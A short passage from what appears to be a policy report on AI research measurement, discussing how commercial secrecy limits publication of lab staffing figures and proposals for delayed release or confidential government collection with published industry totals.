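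Commercial secrecy is harder to overcome. The number of senior people on each team shows rivals what a lab is working on and where to recruit, and a researcher's goals can reveal the lab's strategy. Publishing the figures a year late would make them less useful to competitors but keep them usable for estimating long-run growth. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some sensitive measures, such as the distribution of compute, in confidence and publish industry totals. Industry totals for staff would improve estimates of research labor growth, but comparing labs would still require each lab's own numbers.
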